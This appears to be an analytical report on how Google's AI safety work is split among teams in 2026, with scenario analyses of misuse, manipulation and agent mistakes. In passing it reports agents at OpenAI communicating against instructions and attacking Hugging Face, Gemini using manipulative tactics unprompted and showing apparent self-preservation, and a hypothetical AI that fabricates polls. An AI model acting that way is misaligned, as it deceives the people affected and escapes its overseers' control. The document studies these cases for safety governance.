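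Auditors, however, usually answer to a board or one of its committees. The responsibility team would answer to a division that presents Google's case to governments and has its own reasons to dislike certain findings. Suppose the team found that long conversations with Gemini made some lonely users more isolated. A developer could treat this as a fault to fix, but a lobbyist arguing against new chatbot rules might prefer to delay the study, soften its summary or leave it unpublished.

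This pressure would affect studies of users more than CBRN work. CBRN results go mainly to the people deciding on safeguards, and Google publishes only a summary of them. Studies of users often ask politically awkward questions, and their value depends partly on publication. Even if nobody suppressed a result, managers could favour other topics when they approve next year's projects, and outsiders would never know what the team had wanted to study.

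A policy division also has reasons to want to learn about problems early. Its staff make promises to governments on Google's behalf and have to explain any accident afterwards. If they told a regulator that a model was safe and it then helped someone make a weapon, they would lose much of their credibility. So the division might push for thorough testing while being cautious about what the team publishes. None of the reports shows which tendency is stronger at Google.

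### What evaluators need to see

The objection about access is more concrete, but its strength depends on the kind of test. The lab had earlier distinguished development evaluations from assurance evaluations, which come shortly before a release and use prompts that the developers have not seen. Some distance from the developers does no harm to assurance evaluations, and it may prevent the developers from learning the test. A team in global affairs could run these evaluations well if it received the right version of the model early enough, with the safeguards switched off where necessary.

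Distance hampers development evaluations, which test unfinished versions, more. Suppose engineers decide to let Gemini search a specialized database of proteins. An evaluator who hears about it at the planning stage has months to find biologists and write a test, while one who first sees the tool in a nearly finished model may have to rely on old questions that don't cover it. Both would have the same formal access to the model, but the second would have missed the early conversation about the tool. Such conversations depend heavily on who shares meetings, message channels and a manager.

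Planning ahead helped Google test Gemini 3 Pro, because it already had harder cyberattack challenges ready. People close to the training have a better idea than outsiders of when models will improve and at what.

Global affairs is still part of Google, and its staff can have far more access than an outside tester. Managers could protect that access by guaranteeing the team a place in development meetings or a minimum amount of time with each model before launch. Google's published procedures include neither guarantee. Google (2026) wrote that it evaluates a wide array of risks before launching a model or product, and that experts review its AI launches against responsibility standards. The transfer does not contradict these statements, because Google did not say where those experts work or how early they see a model.

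The staff's two objections conflict to some extent. Evaluators who work closely with developers see more, but they also come to share the developers' deadlines and friendships. Moving them away reduces that influence, but they lose some knowledge. The April 2024 arrangement gave the responsibility team access but less distance from the lab's pressures. Under the new one, the team loses some of that access and answers to a different division with interests of its own, which is a change for the worse unless Google adds protections that it has not announced. That judgement is based on how the two divisions are set up, and could prove wrong if King's team keeps its contacts in the lab and its new managers don't interfere.

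### September to December 2026

All the accounts of the transfer were written before its planned date. They record fears and promises, and later events provide only indirect evidence about either.

One fear was that people would leave. Fortune (2026) published figures from Zeki, which tracks AI talent, on researchers and advanced engineers across the lab. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The lab was still growing, and the ratio began to fall long before the transfer. Fortune published the figures on August 27, so they cannot include anyone who left because of the move in September. There are also no separate figures for the responsibility team, many of whose members may not count as researchers or advanced engineers.

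The named resignations from this period had causes other than the transfer, so they are not evidence about it. Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's AI safety team for more than two years, left in June, citing the Pentagon deal as the trigger, according to Nolan. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Liguori had resigned over the company's current military contracts.

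Google continued to publish safety tests, including an October report on Gemini 4 Argon, so the reorganization does not appear to have stopped such reporting. The report is much weaker evidence about the responsibility team's new position, because Google announced the model within weeks of the planned move, and much of the testing may have taken place while the team was still in DeepMind. A model whose development began after September would provide better evidence, especially if Google said which teams evaluated it and when they first had access.

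The position of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is also unclear. If Helen King moved with her team and remained one of the council's two chairs, she now works outside the lab whose projects the council reviews. That might make the council more independent of DeepMind, or it might bring a lobbying division's concerns into research reviews. If King gave up the post, the council lost the person who most directly connected its judgements to the staff doing the tests.

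## How the four risk areas map onto the teams

By autumn 2026, Google's AI safety staff worked in at least three parts of the company: DeepMind, the global affairs division and the central Trust and Safety team. The tables below place them in the four risk areas of the 2025 strategy paper, first at the end of 2024 and then in late 2026. The first table applies the paper's categories in hindsight, because the lab published them only in April 2025.

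"Shared" marks a cell with more than one group. "Inferred" means a group's known work fits the cell, but no public source assigns that area to the group. "Empty" means public sources place nobody there.

| End of 2024 | Severe harm | Present-day harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Frontier Safety half of ASAT; responsibility reviewers for biology tools (shared) | Gemini Safety; responsibility team; Trust and Safety (shared) |
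| Misalignment | Alignment half of ASAT | Gemini Safety; fairness researchers (shared, inferred) |
| Mistakes | Empty | Responsibility team; Trust and Safety (shared, inferred) |
| Structural risks | Allan Dafoe's governance group (inferred) | Ethics researchers (inferred) |

| Late 2026 | Severe harm | Present-day harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | ASAT; partner teams across Google; responsibility team, now in global affairs (shared) | Gemini Safety; responsibility team; Trust and Safety (shared) |
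| Misalignment | ASAT, with help from Google's security staff | Gemini Safety; ASAT's deep alignment researchers (shared) |
| Mistakes | Empty | Novel AI Testing team; Chrome's security staff; Trust and Safety (shared, inferred) |
| Structural risks | Authors of two papers on groups of AI agents, team unknown (inferred) | Responsibility team's studies of users (inferred) |

Severe misalignment is the only risk area with one main group in both years. The division of work on severe misuse changed the most, because ASAT did much of that work itself in 2024 and now shares it with many other teams.

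The entries for present-day misalignment follow from the paper's broad definition, which covers biased and flattering models. Google's fairness researchers were therefore working on misalignment in the paper's sense, though probably few of them would have used the word.

The evidence for placing the responsibility team in the severe misuse row is stronger for 2026 than for 2024, because Blueprint for Free Speech doesn't report when the team took on its weapons-related tests. The main evidence for 2024 is the biosecurity review of AlphaFold 3.

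### Whether the areas should match the teams at all

Shah and colleagues grouped hazards by countermeasure and wrote that their list of areas "is not a categorization". They did not propose a team structure, and an area need not have its own team.

Because the areas overlap, it makes sense that the lab doesn't have one team per area and that, in most of the cells, several groups work on the same hazard. The overlap doesn't explain why no group works on severe mistakes. The lab explains that gap separately, by arguing that severe mistakes are unlikely.

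The areas should also match the teams to some degree, because people who build similar countermeasures tend to work together. The closest match is inside ASAT, whose two halves in 2024 dealt mainly with misalignment and misuse, the two areas the strategy paper later covered. Shah, the paper's first author, helped lead the team, so the paper may be better read as one team's plan than as a map of the whole lab.

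The team may have left the other two areas out of the paper for the reasons it gave, or those reasons may have seemed stronger because others were already responsible for the work. Public sources don't show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

### Who works on mistakes

No team at Google is publicly described as focusing on mistakes. Work to prevent them is part of testing and releasing products, and the best account of it is Google's February 2026 progress report. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, wrote the foreword.

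The report describes several safeguards for the version of Gemini that operates the Chrome browser. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the agent's proposed actions and vetoes any that don't fit what the user wants. Rules restrict the agent to data related to its task, and users have to confirm payments, social media posts and any use of their login details. Google also tests agents in an imitation of the web, so that an agent that goes wrong doesn't harm real websites or their users. A Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of system, such as advanced agents, though Google doesn't state which division it belongs to.

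Shah and colleagues recommend similar measures for mistakes. They use the term "shield" for a system that checks each action before it takes effect. In their example, a shield kept an AI that controlled data centre cooling within safe operating limits. They also point to the lab's practice of having a person approve an agent's most consequential actions, which Dragan and colleagues want to extend to AGI.

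Staged release is easier to see in medicine. Google has worked since 2015 on AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to Google, its staff and medical partners first checked the model against past cases, then ran a large study with patients in India and Thailand, and also obtained European medical device certification. Local companies then got their own regulatory clearances before using the model in clinics, and the model has since supported nearly a million screenings. A general-purpose model can't go through such trials for everything people might ask of it. Google expands those products to new languages and regions in phases.

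Engineers who make Gemini more capable also reduce its mistakes, so in that sense much of the lab works on mistakes without calling it safety work. But some mistakes come from missing information, which a more capable model may still lack. Shah and colleagues mention that doctors often pass on important facts in conversation. An AI that sees only the digital records could make a bad decision however capable it is.

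The empty cell matters more now than when the paper came out, because Google has moved closer to both settings where the paper considers severe mistakes most plausible. The first is scientific research by AI. The paper's example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which an AI scientist might have developed without understanding the danger if people had not already warned of it. Google planned to open an automated materials science laboratory in Britain in 2026, with Gemini directing the robots. This is the kind of work the paper describes, and Google's description of the laboratory emphasizes faster research without mentioning who would check a proposed material for unexpected hazards. Most new materials are harmless, however, and the laboratory may have ordinary safety staff.

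The second setting is military, and the 2026 Pentagon deal brought Google closer to it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, who was also a core contributor to the strategy paper, describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company and proposing a framework that no one evaluated. His complaint was about broken promises on AI ethics, so it isn't evidence that anyone had found a risk of accidents. Still, public sources don't name a group at Google that would look for severe mistakes in military use, though secrecy would make such a group hard to see.

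### Who works on structural risks

In 2024, the group most likely to work on structural risk was Dafoe's governance team. Dafoe had co-written the article behind the paper's idea of structural risk. There is little public information about what the team did or whether it still existed in late 2026. Shah and Farquhar don't mention it in their July 2026 summary, but that summary covers only ASAT.

Two papers from 2025 are firmer evidence that someone at the lab works on these risks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen when AI agents buy, sell and bargain with one another on people's behalf. It calls the resulting markets a "sandbox economy" and defines their "permeability" as the extent to which events in the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other.

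Their main warning is based on the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. If AI agents traded freely with the rest of the economy, a similar crash among them could spread to ordinary businesses. They also expect inequality to grow. In early studies, people with more capable AI assistants got better deals in negotiations, and assistants that negotiate constantly could turn many small advantages into a large one.

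Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, which would partly insulate the human economy from a crash. They also want the rules in place beforehand, since nobody can supervise an agent that makes thousands of decisions in an instant. But they point out that no single party controls how separate the agent economy is from the human one. One company could isolate its own agents while its competitors did not, which makes this a structural problem as defined in the strategy paper.

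*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that AGI will first appear as a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually. Testers who examined each agent separately could miss what the group can do. The paper again proposes a controlled market, with audits, reputations and human oversight. Both papers are mainly proposals, so they are stronger evidence that the lab is thinking about structural risks than that it is reducing them.

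The first paper's seven authors and the second's five all listed Google DeepMind as their employer, though one also worked at the University of Toronto. None named a team. Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote the first paper, had also worked on the lab's studies of misuse and present-day harms. Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote the second, was a core contributor to the 2025 strategy paper. Because the authors had links to both sides of the lab's safety work, their place in the organization remains unclear.

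A flash crash, a hazard that researchers at the lab are studying, is also hard to fit into the strategy paper's risk categories. Shah and colleagues write in their fuller account that structural risks build up slowly enough to leave "plenty of time" to counteract them in principle, but a crash between trading agents could be over before anyone reacted. It isn't clearly a mistake either, because the harm comes from many agents responding to one another.

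Harm from a group of agents isn't always structural. Blueprint for Free Speech describes an incident at OpenAI in which 1,200 agents built a message board, although they were not supposed to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's systems. This is close to what the second paper warned about. But OpenAI ran all the agents, and better controls there could have prevented the attack, so it wouldn't count as a structural risk under the strategy paper's definition.

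Competition between AI developers is a clearer structural risk, and executives and policy staff are best placed to work on it. Axios reported that in July 2026 Hassabis called for an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI that would answer to the US government. The lab also had a senior director of frontier AI policy and global affairs, Owen Larter. The AGI Futures Council also discusses national and international standards.

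From this point of view, moving the responsibility team to global affairs makes some sense, because it puts people who study AI's social effects near those who negotiate the rules. However, global affairs represents one of the competitors.

### Four rules that might explain the boundaries

Google has explained particular reorganizations but has not published a general rule for dividing safety work. Four possible rules are worth testing against the placements above: dividing the work by who has bad intent, by how severe or distant the harm is, by how close the work is to training, or by what expertise it needs.

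The strategy paper separates risks by intent. Teams organized the same way would have one group for hostile users, another for hostile AI, and others for hazards with no adversary. ASAT's two halves came close to this in 2024, and Trust and Safety's focus on abuse also fits, but most other work isn't assigned this way. Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers misalignment alongside attacks by people. Interpretability researchers, who mainly study misalignment, helped build the probes that detect misuse. The responsibility team tested for weapons risks, where the user is the adversary, and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, which often involve no adversary.

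Intent probably doesn't work as a rule for matching risks to teams, because the same tools work against different adversaries. The strategy paper recommends treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider and limiting it with access controls and monitoring. Those methods come from computer security, so staff who know how to protect a model from theft can also help contain it.

Severity of harm better explains how the teams divided their work in 2024. ASAT worked on existential risk while other teams handled current products, and the lab had one council for extreme risks and another for responsibility in general. ASAT's leaders still describe their team as focused on more severe harms from more advanced AI. But the responsibility side was never confined to minor harms. In slides from September 2024, Belias described the lab as evaluating its systems against "a broad spectrum of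 AI-related risks". In July 2026, Helen King spoke for the lab on biological risks in her interview with Axios. The FSF has also expanded to cover lesser harms, through its tracked capability levels.

The risk areas are hard to map onto the teams partly because severe harms are no longer necessarily distant. When models could barely help with a biological weapon, preparing for extreme risks and preparing for distant ones were the same job. Once the lab had to check each new model for such abilities, that job came to resemble the ordinary pre-release testing that responsibility staff already did. Meanwhile, ASAT has started to work on current versions of Gemini.

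When Google moved the Responsible AI teams in April 2024, Pichai said the reason was to bring them closer to model training. There is also a technical argument for placing some safety teams close to training. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, whereas the other three risk areas also depend on how people use the system. On that view, misalignment researchers would belong beside the model builders, while other safety staff could work elsewhere.

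The late 2026 arrangement fits this rule fairly well. ASAT appears to have stayed in the lab, Gemini Safety works on training directly, and the responsibility team and Trust and Safety are outside it. The main exception is weapons-related testing, since its testers need early access to new models but some or all of them moved to global affairs. The rule fits the past badly, since ASAT kept away from Gemini's daily priorities for years while working in the same lab. The research on agent economies needs no access to training, but it was done by people at DeepMind.

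Expertise best explains who worked on each project. Interpretability researchers built probes because probes read a model's internal activity. Researchers who knew how to run experiments with ordinary users tested Gemini's ability to manipulate people, and ASAT designed the stealth tests. Google told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025 that it may bring in outside evaluators if a test for dangerous capabilities needs their expertise.

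This rule is hard to disprove, because people become experts in whatever they work on. It does make one testable prediction, that people with different skills will be in different teams. But the responsibility team included both people testing for biological weapons and people studying lonely users of chatbots, and Google moved them together. Some of them asked to join research teams in the lab, where their skills presumably fitted, and Google refused. Expertise therefore seems to decide who does the work, but not whom they report to. Of the four rules, closeness to training best fits the reporting lines in late 2026, though weapons-related testing is a serious exception.

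### A user who wants help with a cyberattack

Before a Gemini model comes out, several groups prepare for requests such as a user asking for a program to break into a hospital's network. A partner team devised the framework for testing cyberattack skills, and ASAT helps assess the results. Outside organizations also test the model. For Gemini 3, Google named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the evaluators and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, but it didn't specify which of them tested cyber skills. The lab's Launch Review forum then approves the release.

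When the request arrives, training should make Gemini refuse, and a probe may flag the conversation. If both fail, Google also has automated systems and human reviewers that look for signs of misuse after launch. Responsibility for the release decision is clear, at least formally, while responsibility for the tests and safeguards is shared. Public sources don't identify who would decide to close the account once misuse is detected, or who would warn the hospital.

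The responsibility team's role in cyber testing is also uncertain. Most descriptions of its testing mention only nuclear, biological and chemical risks. But DIGITIMES reported that staff were concerned about cybersecurity threats, which suggests that the team did some cyber testing too. If so, public accounts of that testing omit one of the groups involved.

### A chatbot that manipulates people

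A manipulative chatbot could belong to three risk areas, depending on why it manipulates. If a fraudster has told it to frighten people into sending money, that is misuse. The FSF covers severe cases of this. The researchers who ran the manipulation experiments on Gemini 3 Pro probably came from the responsibility side of the lab.

The chatbot might also manipulate people because its training rewarded it for doing so. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that helps plan a city and aims to give every neighbourhood the same layout. It invents polls showing public support and hides complaints, reasoning that people would agree with it if they knew better. This is misalignment, so ASAT would study it and Gemini Safety might try to train the model not to do it. Flattery is a milder form. Google reported reducing it in Gemini 3 but did not credit a team.

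In a third version, nobody intends harm and no single reply is manipulative, but a user comes to depend on the chatbot and sees less of other people. The strategy paper lists harms like this among its structural risks. The responsibility team still studies such psychological effects, now as part of global affairs.

A user, or a researcher reading one conversation, might not be able to tell these cases apart. They are closely connected, since in experiments Gemini 3 Pro used some manipulative tactics even when the researchers had not asked for them. That finding is more relevant to the people who train Gemini than to those who guard against fraudsters. Responsibility for testing deliberate manipulation is fairly clear, but correcting the model is a shared task, and it is unknown who could require a change to Gemini if the responsibility team found a problem.

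### An agent that damages a power grid by mistake

Suppose an electricity company's Gemini-based agent overloads a power line that needs maintenance, as in the strategy paper's example of a mistake. The FSF would probably not catch the problem, because an agent that merely lacks information about a power line's condition doesn't reach any of the framework's thresholds.

Google's product safeguards might not catch it either. A checker like the one in Chrome compares an action with what the user wants, and here the operator wants to send power down that line. Asking the operator to confirm would help only if the operator knew about the maintenance. A shield like those used in data centres would work better, since it could enforce a safe limit on the load. But somebody would have to set the limit for each line and update it when a line deteriorated. The electricity company is better placed to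 do that than Google, and public sources don't show whether anyone at Google would check that the company had done so.

After the power cut, investigators would need to find out what information the agent had. ASAT is the group at Google best known for this kind of work, which Shah and Farquhar call "model forensics", meaning research into whether suspicious behaviour came from bad intent. The team's interpretability researchers had already investigated Gemini's apparent self-preservation in this way. ASAT has also built Gram, an automated tool that tests models for sabotage and looks for the root cause when one misbehaves.

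The answer would decide which risk area the accident belonged to. If the agent had read the maintenance notice and ignored it to finish its task sooner, the accident would be a case of misalignment, and ASAT would have good reason to keep working on it. If the notice had been only on a whiteboard in the control room, the accident would be a mistake. The electricity company could fix its own procedures, but no public source names the group at Google that would look for the same weakness in other customers' agents.
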